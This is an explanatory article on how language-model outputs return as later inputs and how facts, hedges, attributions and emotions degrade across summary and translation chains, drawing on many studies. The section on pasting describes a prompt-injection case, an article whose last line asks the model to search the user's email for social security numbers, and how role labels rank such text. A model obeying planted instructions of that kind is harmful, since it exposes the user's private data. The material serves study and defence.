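# How the outputs of language models return in later prompts, and what information survives

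## How a model's output returns to it as input

Reingestion is the return of text that a language model wrote earlier as part of a later input, to the same model or to another. A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Well-known products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary work keeps bringing old outputs back as inputs, even where no system stores anything for the model, although users and engineers commonly treat each new exchange as a fresh start. For example, a user pastes the text into a new prompt, a model summarises or translates it, someone edits the document that contains it, a search system retrieves it, or a software tool passes it on. They add that the returning text is often partial, stale or altered.

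### What one request contains

A model's response depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training fixed, and its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who use the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can reference while it writes a response, including the response itself. Programmers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the newer Claude models take up to a million of them. The application's standing instructions, all the messages so far, any attached documents and images, the descriptions of available tools and any results from those tools count towards that limit. The model uses all of this to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so from the second token of any reply onward, the input includes the model's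 own output.

The model retains none of this afterwards, because a request does not change its weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless" by default, which means that each request must include the full conversation history. When someone types a third question into a chat window, the application sends all three questions and the two earlier answers, so the model appears to remember them. Anthropic is testing message threads, in which its servers store the conversation and the application sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and storing the conversation does not change the weights either. Long conversations eventually reach the limit of the context window. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT then cuts the history, and the user may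 not know which parts are missing.

Training on model outputs differs from reingestion because it changes the weights of a later model. Salem and colleagues note that repeated rounds of such training can degrade a model's performance and reduce the diversity of what it writes, an effect researchers call model collapse. In reingestion the weights stay fixed, and the old text affects the model only while it is in the context window.

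Every message in a request is labeled with a role, which determines whether its instructions count and which others they outrank. OpenAI's scheme has five roles: system for the company's own messages, developer for the maker of the application, user for the person typing, assistant for what the model wrote, and tool for the output of other programs. The user label also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Instructions in system messages outrank those in developer messages, which outrank those in user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted text inside any message. In October 2026 OpenAI regrouped its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking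 of roles fundamentally unchanged.

The application sets the role label. Both companies let developers send assistant messages that no model wrote, so the label doesn't prove who wrote a text. Anthropic does authenticate the working notes, called thinking, that some models write before they answer. The notes carry a cryptographic signature, which lets the interface check that they are genuine. The text of the answer has no such signature.

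### Tools, retrieval and stored memory

A model can only write text, so it acts on the world through tools. The application lists the available tools in the prompt. To use one, the model writes it a message, such as a search query or a few lines of code. A program outside the model runs the request and appends the result to the conversation as a tool message, and the application calls the model again with the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. A model that works in such a loop, often over many steps, is called an agent. By the tenth step, most of its context window may be its own earlier requests and their results.

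Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts a search in front of the answer. Rathee, V and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Corpus Feedback*, a survey of the technique, set it out in two stages. For a query q, a program called the retriever scores the documents in a collection and selects the best k of them, d₁ to dₖ. The model, G, then writes its answer from the query and those documents together:

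a = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ)

Older retrievers score a document by the exact words it shares with the query. Newer ones convert both into lists of numbers and compare them for similarity of meaning, and a slower, more thorough ranking program often reorders the results. The model can use only the documents it receives, so its answer tends to be worse if the retriever misses the document with the answer or includes irrelevant ones. Retrievers select documents for their relevance to the query, regardless of who or what wrote them, and some documents on the open web are AI-written.

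Memory features deliberately return a model's output to it as input. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a file that Anthropic describes as "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions". The notes cover commands that worked, patterns in the project, and mistakes to avoid. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever is less, into the context of a new session, so the session may start with only part of the model's notes.

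### One paragraph over a month

Suppose a warehouse manager asks a model to write up a trial of handheld scanners, and the model produces this:

The scanner trial in Leeds probably cut picking errors by about 12%, but it ran for only six weeks. I suggest checking the figures with finance before extending it.

In that first session, the paragraph is an assistant message. The manager's request and the spreadsheet behind the 12% figure appear earlier in the same context window, so the model could use them to answer a follow-up question about the figure. Its last sentence is an imperative, but under OpenAI's ranking that sentence has no authority over the model, because the model wrote it.

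The next day the manager opens a new session, pastes in the paragraph and asks for a subject line. The words are the same, but the bold heading may have become plain text, and the new session doesn't include the spreadsheet. The paragraph is also now labeled as part of a user message, which raises its rank. Unless the manager put quotation marks around it, "Check the figures with finance" could be read as an instruction with a user's authority. A competent model will gather from the context that the manager wants only a subject line, and OpenAI tells its models to read for intent in this way. OpenAI also describes a riskier case, in which a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line asks for a search of the user's email for social security numbers. Pasting raises the rank of that text too, and the model should ask the user before acting on it.

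The manager emails the paragraph to a colleague, who uses an assistant in the mail program to summarise it. The program puts the email in a prompt, either as user text or as a tool result depending on its design, with the manager's name in the sender line. The summary reads: "Leeds scanner trial cut picking errors by 12%. Extension awaits finance." This is reasonable, but it omits "probably", "about" and the six-week limit. It also presents advice as a report of the current situation, so the second sentence is false if finance has never heard of the trial.

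The colleague saves the summary to a shared folder, which doesn't change its wording. The file has no role labels, because those exist only inside requests. It has a name and a date, and its owner is the colleague.

A month later, someone at another site asks the company's RAG assistant whether scanners reduce errors. The retriever finds the file, and the application adds it to the prompt, again as a tool result or as data in a user message. The model answers that scanners reduce errors by 12% and cites the colleague. That answer is too confident, and if finance has since corrected the figure, it is also out of date. The same model may have written the original draft, in which case it is now presenting its own tentative estimate as an established company figure from a human colleague.

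### What a model loses with the label

Researchers can test how much the role label affects a model's answers, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put each of 150 short texts into a conversation three times, as an assistant message, as a user message and as a system message, and changed nothing else. Then they asked the model who had written the text. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant position and at most 0.07 when it was in either of the others. The answer followed the label, and the text did not have to come from the model.

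Of the 25 models tested, only seven could identify their own messages in this sense. Another six had a distinct internal representation of assistant messages but did not use it when asked, and twelve showed neither the ability nor the internal difference. To check that this difference causes the models' answers, the team overwrote it in six of the models, one of them in two modes. When they gave an assistant message the internal mark of a user message, the rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The reverse edit made the models identify the user's messages as their own, strongly in some models and barely in others.

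The label also affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In Li and colleagues' guessing game, the writer of a message claims to have picked a secret number. The model should invite a guess if the message has the assistant label and make a guess if it has the user label. Several of the models distinguished the two cases, and editing the internal mark shifted which role they played. The edit did not affect plain reading, as the edited models could still give the last number in the message correctly at least 93% of the time under either label. A model that gets its own paragraph back as user text can therefore be expected to understand it just as well but treat it as someone else's.

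*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models can recognise their own writing from the text alone by asking them to pick their own solution from a pair of computer programs. The results were largely negative. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Most models chose the longer program, so those that wrote long programs appeared to recognise their own work, while those that wrote short ones scored well below chance. According to the short review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work is divided: one group found some ability, a second found no consistent ability, and a third got mixed results across models.

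Some trace does survive in the text, however. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model's predictions for the next token concentrate on a few options and high when they spread over many. Models had lower entropy on text they had generated themselves than on text from other models, even when the experimenters told all of them to write as a pirate or as a scientist. The two findings are compatible because a model's predictions can register familiar text without the model being able to report that it wrote it. For the warehouse paragraph, the distinction would matter only at the pasting step, because the summary is in the summarising model's words. This trace is different from a watermark, which is a statistical pattern placed in text so that software can later recognise it.

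### The routes side by side

The entries below follow from what each operation does to a text. How often each loss occurs depends on the model and the instruction. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) measured the losses from translation directly. It sent texts back and forth between English and French or Thai, and found that longer chains distorted them more and that adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. Tighter instructions and control of the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token, reduced the distortion.

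| Route | Wording | Facts | Hedges | Formatting | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Same | Same, within the part the user copied | Same, within that part | Bold, links and tables may vanish | Assistant label becomes user label |
| Summarising | New and shorter | Many drop out; the rest may merge | Go early, since the sentence reads well without them | The summary has its own | Usually gone, unless the summary names its source |
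| Translating | All new | Mostly stay; names, units and technical terms can shift | Can grow stronger or weaker | Mostly stays | The translation may pass for an original |
| Editing | Changes where the user asked, and sometimes elsewhere | Stay unless an edit touches them | At risk in any request for brevity or confidence | Often changes | Human and model words mix with no visible border |
| Memory | Often condensed into notes | Only those the model chose to record; they age | A guess may become a flat statement | Lists and short lines | The note survives, the evidence for it often does not |
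| Retrieval | Same, but in extracts | Only those in the extract; they age | Lost if the caveat is in another extract | Often plain text | A title or address may remain, rarely the fact that a model wrote it |

Pasting and retrieval mostly preserve a text's wording but tend to lose the record of where it came from. Summarising tends to lose that record too, and it also degrades the content. Real documents usually go through several of these routes in a row.

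### The chain in symbols

Researchers study such sequences as transmission chains, in which each model receives only the text that the previous step produced. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed the design from experiments on how stories change as people retell them. One step looks like this:

xₙ₊₁ ~ T(xₙ | p)

In the formula xₙ₊₁ ~ T(xₙ | p), x₀ is the original text, xₙ is the text after n steps, and p is the instruction, such as "summarise this in fifty words". T(xₙ | p) is the probability distribution over the texts the model might write when it receives xₙ with that instruction, and the sign ~ means that the next text is one random draw from it. If different models or instructions take turns, T and p change from step to step. An ordinary chat is not a chain in this sense, because the application resends the whole history, so the model still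 receives the original. Perez and colleagues tracked properties such as length and positivity along their chains and found attractors, which are forms that the text tends towards under repeated rewriting and then keeps.

A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any chain can do. In words: a later text cannot hold more information about the original than the text before it held, unless the model draws on another source. In symbols:

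I(X₀; Xₙ₊₁) ≤ I(X₀; Xₙ)

The quantity I(X; Y) is the mutual information of X and Y, the average amount by which reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. The letters are capitals because the theorem concerns averages over many possible originals. The proof is short. Once a reader has Xₙ, the next text can add nothing about X₀, because the model wrote it from Xₙ alone. That gives

I(X₀; Xₙ) = I(X₀; Xₙ₊₁) + I(X₀; Xₙ | Xₙ₊₁)

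where the last term is whatever the older text could still tell a reader who has the newer one. That term can be zero, as with an exact copy, but it can never be negative. The theorem sets no speed for the loss and has nothing to do with quality: a rewrite can be clearer than its source in every way and still hold less of the original.

Suppose a memo gives the month of an inspection, and all twelve months were equally likely beforehand. The month carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A summary gives only "in the second quarter", which carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The next model, asked to be more specific, writes "in May", which has a one in three chance of being right. That answer still carries at most 2 bits about the memo, even though it looks more informative than the summary, because the model had only the quarter to work from.

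If the same model searches the company calendar before it writes, finds the inspection and puts in the correct month, the full 3.6 bits are restored. This does not contradict the theorem, because its condition no longer holds once the calendar provides a second path from the original fact to the new text. The model's weights can also provide one. If a summary of an article on the first moon landing omits the year, a later model can restore 1969 from training, so a fact at the end of a chain may not have come through the earlier texts. The second path sometimes introduces errors. Suppose a notice says that a museum, which normally closes on Mondays, will close on Tuesdays this year, and the summary says only that it closes one day a week. A model that fills the gap from its training will write Monday.

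## A news story relayed through a hundred AI summaries

The data-processing inequality allows a chain to lose facts, but it doesn't predict which facts will be lost or how quickly. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured both by passing short texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous text and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After step 100 came what they call the recovery step, in which they instructed the model to share the text with a human reader instead. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, they ran 100 separate chains for each text and averaged the results.

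### The library story

The first source text was an invented 195-word news article. In it, the Riverside city council votes 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three public libraries. The library director, Susan Park, calls the renovation a turning point for public education. Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan, argues that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget is likely to grow, citing a 2019 parks project that ran 40% over. In a survey, 62% of residents support the plan, 27% oppose it and 11% are undecided. The article also includes the extra floor space, the number of new jobs, several dates and the mayor's reservations.

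Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in this article and tracked them along each chain. After 100 steps, the average text had about 50 words and 8.8 of the details, or 34%. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the count hardly changed after that. In the table, the half-life for each type of detail is the step at which only half of the details of that type remain.

| Type of detail | Example | Share left after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
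|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | About 100 |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million | Over 50% | Over 100 |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People | Robert Tran | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | "turning point" | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1 |

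They also print one final text, which they later gave to human readers. By a plain count, it keeps about ten of the 26 details, slightly more than the average. It omits Tran and the 27% who oppose the plan. Tran's complaint about the timeline now appears as a fact about the project, which faces "a high probability of schedule delays". In the article, 40% was the overrun of a finished parks project, but in the final text the libraries face "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". The text also dates the start of the work to January 2024. The article gave only the month, and the right year was probably 2025, since the article described a two-year plan ending in September 2026.

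Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as "compression without substitution", meaning that the chain deletes information and puts nothing in its place. The falling word count supports this description on average. But a tally of surviving details can count the 40% as kept, and it leaves out additions such as an invented year. Another of their finished texts departs much further from its source, a post by someone who was leaving a job on 15 March and moving to Seattle. The final version describes a user who starts a job on 15 March, is in the "Immersion" phase of onboarding and needs housing near a light rail line. The post contained nothing about onboarding, housing or trains. Ghafouri and Ferrara print too few finished texts to show how common such inventions are.

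The recovery step restored almost nothing, raising the average count from 8.7 details to 8.8. The inequality predicts this, because the last model had only the hundredth text to work from. The library story is a strict test because its people are invented, so the model could not fill the gaps from its weights. *ConCise* (2026) applies the same inequality to summaries that a model repeatedly rewrites, where facts from the early rounds fade further with each version.

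### Half-lives and the plateau

Suppose that every detail had the same chance r of surviving each step. A fall from 26 details to 9 in 20 steps then gives

26 × r²⁰ = 9, so r = (9/26)^(1/20) ≈ 0.948

Each step would keep about 95% of the details, which is a half-life of 13 steps. At that rate, 100 steps would leave 26 × 0.948¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1 of a detail on average, so most chains would end with none. The real chains ended with an average of 8.8 details, and between steps 20 and 100 they kept well over 99.9% of their remaining details at each step.

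A mixture of fragile and stable details produces the right curve. If 17 fragile details have a half-life of three steps and nine stable ones never drop out, the count is about 17.5 after three steps, 9.2 after 20 and 9 after 100. Once the fragile details are gone, the chain appears to have stopped losing anything.

The actual figures are less tidy than this. One of the middle rows in the table has a half-life of seven steps, yet at least a quarter of its details remained after 100 steps. At a constant rate of loss, only about one in 20,000 would remain. Some of these categories probably contain both kinds of detail. Among the dates, for example, "Tuesday" matters only while the announcement is news, but the completion date matters until the work is finished. The summaries also get shorter and denser, and a model that receives 50 dense words has less to cut than one that receives 195. The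 published averages can't separate these two explanations, but the second can't by itself explain why every chain kept a place name while half of them lost the hedges immediately.

### Hedged and confident claims

In the second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara varied how sure a text sounded. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight loss, ranging from extreme caution ("remains speculative") to extreme confidence ("mathematical fact"). On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 4.81 points to 0.60. The hedged texts gained up to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones lost up to 2.60. The originally assertive texts still scored slightly higher, at 4.54 compared with 4.29 for the hedged ones.

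A relay that drops most comments on how sure the writer is would explain both these results and the library story, where the hedges had a half-life of one step. A cautious text becomes firmer when it loses "speculative", and a boastful one becomes milder when it loses "irrefutable fact". The results seem to conflict because removing hedges should make texts sound more confident, and half of these ended up sounding less so. But Ghafouri and Ferrara measured different things in the two studies. In the library story they looked for two particular expressions, the budget that was "likely to increase" and the mayor who "acknowledged concerns", while in the sweetener study they scored the tone of the whole text.

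The final version of one very assertive text fits this explanation well. It is a single plain sentence stating that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. The cautious example is more complicated. Its source described any link to weight as hypothetical and mentioned that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The final version cites "recent research" and states that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day. It still contains hedges, such as "may not be as effective", but they are attached to a firmer claim than the source made. A moderate tone at the end of a chain is therefore poor evidence of how sure the original author was.

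Doubt can also disappear before anyone writes it down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent nearly evenly split between two search queries still has to send one of them. The query doesn't show how close the choice was, and later steps treat the result as settled. When the team passed a signal of uncertainty along with the result, the receiving models were less overconfident in every case they tested. Such a signal would also have to survive any summarising on the way, since the relay dropped the library story's doubts even though they were stated in plain words.

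### Viewpoints, arguments and emotions

A text on data privacy presented three views and attributed each to some people. On average, only 0.91 of the three remained after 100 steps. That figure probably overstates the loss, because a view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, which is a hard test for a very short text. Words of balance, such as "however" and "on the other hand", fell from 3.39 to 1.24 per hundred words, while words such as "framework", "pillars" and "dimensions" rose from 3.39 to 5.91. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The final version of the example is a numbered list with entries such as "Utility vs. Security", and it no longer attributes the views to anyone, just as the library story lost Robert Tran.

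The fourth study used texts about apartment buildings in residential areas and about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text had one strong and one weak argument on each side. Here "strong" means that an argument comes readily to mind and seems relevant to the decision. Strong arguments kept 25% of their key terms and weak ones 14%, while arguments in favour kept 19% and those against kept 20%. Most of the gap between strong and weak arguments appeared only when they shared a text. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when it went through a chain alone and 14% when it shared a text with other arguments.

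Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain filters arguments by quality and not by ideology. The claim about ideology is well supported for these two topics, but the claim about quality is weaker because another language model provided the ratings that confirmed which arguments were strong. The researchers took the idea of strong and weak arguments from earlier research with people, but they had adapted the texts. The result may partly show that one model tends to keep the arguments another rates highly.

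The last studies used social media posts about the same change of job. One set varied in emotional intensity, which a judging model rated from 1 to 7. The most intense post, which began with "I'M SHAKING", fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below the final score of 1.83 for a post that had started much calmer. In the other set, each post expressed a different emotion. After 100 steps, the judge identified the original emotion in 96% of the anxious texts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but in only 32% of the hopeful ones and 4% of the disgusted ones.

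The judge classified 61% of the formerly disgusted texts as hopeful. It had to pick one of the five emotions and could not answer "neutral". The disgusted post was about escaping a hated company for a new job in Seattle. Once the model had removed the insults, mostly the new job remained, and hope may have been the closest label.

The recovery step changed the texts' emotions a lot, though it had made little difference to their facts. The share of anxious texts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry texts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%, mostly because they now read as hopeful. Joyful texts stayed joyful. A model can supply a tone from its training at any point, even though it can't restore a name it has never seen. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that mentioning a human reader prompted the model to be encouraging, a habit it had learned as part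 of being helpful, but they didn't test other wordings of the final instruction.

### What human readers made of the results

For each type of content, about 200 people read either the original or a finished text. Readers of the original library article answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly (81%), and readers of the finished version answered 1.69 (42%). (One table in the paper gives 3.49 for the first figure, which is probably a slip, since it doesn't match the 81%.) Among readers of the finished version, 78% got the cost right and 88% the level of public support, but only 2% gave the right number of jobs and 1% named Tran as the critic. The finished version contains neither of the last two answers, so those scores measure the text more than readers' memory. The jobs question included the option that the article hadn't given the number, but readers who chose it scored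 zero on that question, even though they were right about the text. Support for the renovation did not differ significantly between the groups.

Readers noticed some of the losses. The library story's rating as a basis for an opinion fell from 3.49 out of 7 for the original to 2.86 for the final version. Agreement that the campus speech text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, and the rating of how genuine the intense emotional post seemed fell from 6.02 to 4.74.

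By contrast, readers rated the sweetener texts higher after the relay. They found the finished version of the hedged text more credible than the original (4.42 against 3.78) and its level of confidence more appropriate (4.74 against 3.72). The assertive text improved in the same way. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a warning that relayed text can gain authority as it loses substance. That may be right, but the originals were deliberately awkward. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called its claims "beyond question", so almost any sensible rewrite would have seemed more credible. Each group also read only one finished text per source, so the ratings depend on which of the hundred chains it came from.

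### Why chains settle

There is an older theory of what happens when learners learn from other learners. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled a language passing down the generations. Each learner hears some sentences d from the previous learner, infers which language h produced them, and then produces new sentences for the next. Before hearing anything, the learner considers some languages more likely than others, and these starting probabilities P(h) are the learner's prior. The sentences then change the probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

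P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language at random with these updated probabilities, the chain converges on the prior. After enough generations, the chance of finding a particular language is just the probability that learners gave it before hearing a word, whatever the first speaker spoke. The key step is to check that the prior reproduces itself. If one generation's languages follow P(h), then the chance that the next learner picks the language h′ is

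Σ_d P(h′ | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

so the next generation follows the prior as well. As long as every language can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, this is the only stable outcome and the chain approaches it from any start. Hearing more sentences slows the approach without changing the destination. The result is different for learners who always pick the most probable language. In that case the amount of information that passes between generations also affects where the chain ends.

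The simplest version has two states, hedged and plain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each relay step removes the hedge from a hedged claim with probability 0.40 and adds a hedge to a plain claim with probability 0.02. In the long run, the share of hedged claims is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%. Each step multiplies the distance from that share by 1 − 0.02 − 0.40 = 0.58, so after ten steps less than half a percent of the original difference is left. By then, texts that began with many hedges and texts that began with none have practically the same share of hedged claims. The ten sweetener texts converged in a similar way, although their tone varied by degree rather than between two states.

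By contrast, once a name or a number is gone, as Tran's name is, the chance of its return is close to zero. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state like this, which a chain enters and never leaves. If every step had even a tiny fixed chance of dropping a detail, all 26 details would eventually be lost. The plateau at nine may therefore be a very slow decline, and a hundred steps are too few to tell.

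*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) sums up the prediction of iterated learning as a drift away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. Whether a language model has expectations in this sense is open to question, and Perez and colleagues chose a definition of an attractor that does not require it. They measured a property of a text, such as its length, at the start and end of many chains and fitted a straight line:

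final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly converges to I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, so at a strength of 1 the starting value makes no difference. In the sweetener study, the gap between the more hedged and the more assertive half of the texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to an s of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

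Perez and colleagues tested six models in chains of 50 steps and found stronger attractors under looser instructions. Attraction was strongest when the model was told to continue a text, weaker when it was told to take inspiration from the text, and weakest when it was told to rephrase it. The instruction can also determine whether a chain settles at all. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran the same model in two loops. The meaning settled into a stable region when the model paraphrased its previous output, but kept shifting when the model negated that output.

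Wording can settle too. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always picked the most probable token, the chains soon began to repeat themselves. One small model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random choice delayed the repetition, and whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, though individual sentences in them did. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific abstracts. As a model repeatedly refined them, they approached a form that it favoured, fluctuating more at the default temperature. The library chains used random choice, so their wording could keep changing while the same nine or so details remained.

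### Other instructions and other models

Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one relay instruction, which asked for "the important parts". A model that drops the number of new jobs is arguably following that instruction. Whether the text shrinks also depends on the model. In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the small version of Llama 3, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

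Zeng (2026) tried the opposite instruction in *Faithful, Not Corrective*. At each of six steps, the model had to reissue a complete work brief, in ordinary prose or in one of several structured formats. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every format. An instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly raised this to 100%. By comparison, the library story's average early survival rate of 95% per step would leave 73% of the facts after six steps.

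The weaker model in the same experiment, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It did best with ordinary prose and the instruction to copy exactly. With a fixed form of named fields, it lost more facts at the first step, when it had to convert the prose, but only 4.7 percentage points over the remaining steps, compared with 21.8 for unrestricted prose. Zeng concludes that a chain collapses only if the model is weak or its task is to transform the text instead of passing it on.

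This is good evidence that losing two-thirds of the facts isn't inevitable. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to doubt and attribution, because the briefs contained no opinions, quotations or hedges. The two experiments also differ in model, length and subject, so we can't measure the effect of the instruction by comparing them. The direct test would be to rerun the library story and change only the words "the important parts".

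Faithful copying also preserves errors. In some of the weaker model's chains, Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in the unaltered chains. No other fact in the brief could have revealed the mistake. A relay that kept every detail of the library story would likewise keep January 2024 once one model had written it.

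## An article translated out of English and back a hundred times

With the small models of 2024, a text sent through a chain of translations could end up much further from the original than the library story did, even though translators, unlike summarisers, are supposed to keep everything. Most of the evidence comes from *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, published in February 2025. The team took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles. A model translated each text from English into another language and back, then did the same with the result, for 100 round trips in all. The other language, or bridge, was French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. Most chains used one of two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. The team instructed the models to preserve all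 the original meaning.

### A lorry driver's fine

One of the news articles was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back into English. After two round trips, there was only one slab, and the car was damaged rather than wrecked. After ten, a large rock had fallen off a bus, and the bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, a rock had struck the bus as it changed lanes in a city, there had been an explosion, and the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. By the hundredth round trip, the compensation went to a small car, and the article no longer mentioned the driver or the fine.

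The library story mostly shrank, whereas this one stayed about the same length and accumulated false details. A summariser can leave out a detail that is hard to render, but a translator has to put something in its place. Thai nouns have no plural form, which may be how several slabs became one. Each wrong version is an ordinary English sentence, so the next translator can't tell from it that anything is wrong. The number 50,000 survived all 100 round trips, so a check that looked only for the number would have missed that it changed from the value of a car to a fine and finally to compensation.

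### How quickly the facts went

To score the texts, the team used FActScore, a method that splits a text into single claims and has another model check each claim against a reference. Here the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reference was the original English text:

score = claims that the original supports / all claims in the translated text

A text that has lost half its details but added nothing false still scores 1. The count of details in the library story measured losses but not false additions, so the scores from the two experiments are not comparable.

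The table gives the average change in the score per round trip.

| Texts | French, Llama | French, Mistral | Thai, Llama | Thai, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | −0.005 | −0.014 | −0.026 | −0.040 |
| News articles | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.018 | −0.038 |
| Film scripts | −0.006 | −0.008 | −0.015 | −0.039 |

These figures probably give extra weight to the early rounds, when the score drops fastest. They can't be plain averages over all 100 rounds, because the score starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, so its average drop per round can't be more than 0.01. The figures are useful for comparing languages and models, but not for working out the score at a particular round.

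The team expected bridge languages that resemble English to do best, and German and Dutch did come close to French. The alphabet alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters but, with Mistral, lost facts slightly faster than Chinese in all three collections. The team also suggests that the models were trained on too little text in some languages, and later evidence supports this. In *M-GATE*, a set of language tests that includes single round trips through 29 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between each language's average score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

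### Mixing languages and models

In another set of news chains, Llama or Mistral, chosen at random, did each translation. With Thai as the bridge language, the average change was −0.035, slightly better than Mistral alone and much worse than Llama alone. Llama generally could not undo Mistral's mistranslations, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. With French, the mixed chain averaged −0.007, no better than Mistral alone.

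The team then translated news articles through two or four bridge languages, in random order, before each return to English. Almost nothing of the originals was left after ten rounds.

| Bridges | Models | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 0.054 | 0.04 |

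A score of 0.063 means that the original supported about one claim in sixteen. Adding Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, raised this to about one in thirteen, which the team attributes to Gemma's larger size. This small gain had disappeared by round 100.

The chain with four bridge languages did worst, which the team takes as a sign that more languages speed up the distortion. But each round of that chain has five translations, while a round with two bridge languages has three. By the tenth round, the article had been translated 50 times in the longer chain and 30 times in the shorter ones, so the number of translations alone could explain the difference.

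### Temperature and instructions

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token v a score z(v). The software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σ_v exp(z(v)/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. Suppose the software is choosing between two words, and one scores a point higher than the other. It picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.25. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks that word. Even then, a model may not give the same answer twice. Burkert and colleagues explain that small rounding differences in the hardware can reverse the ranking of two words with nearly equal scores.

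*Broken Telephone* tested five temperatures, from almost 0 to 1, by having Llama translate 30 news articles into French and back. At the lowest temperature, the factual score dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At 1, it fell fastest and never levelled off. One article reported that UEFA, the governing body of European football, had fined the English and Irish associations over the booing of their anthems. After 100 round trips at the lowest temperature, that was still the story. At 0.5, the booing had become an insult to the anthems, and at 0.75, the anthems themselves were described as offensive. At 1, the article mentioned only "incidents" before the match, which is vague but not false.

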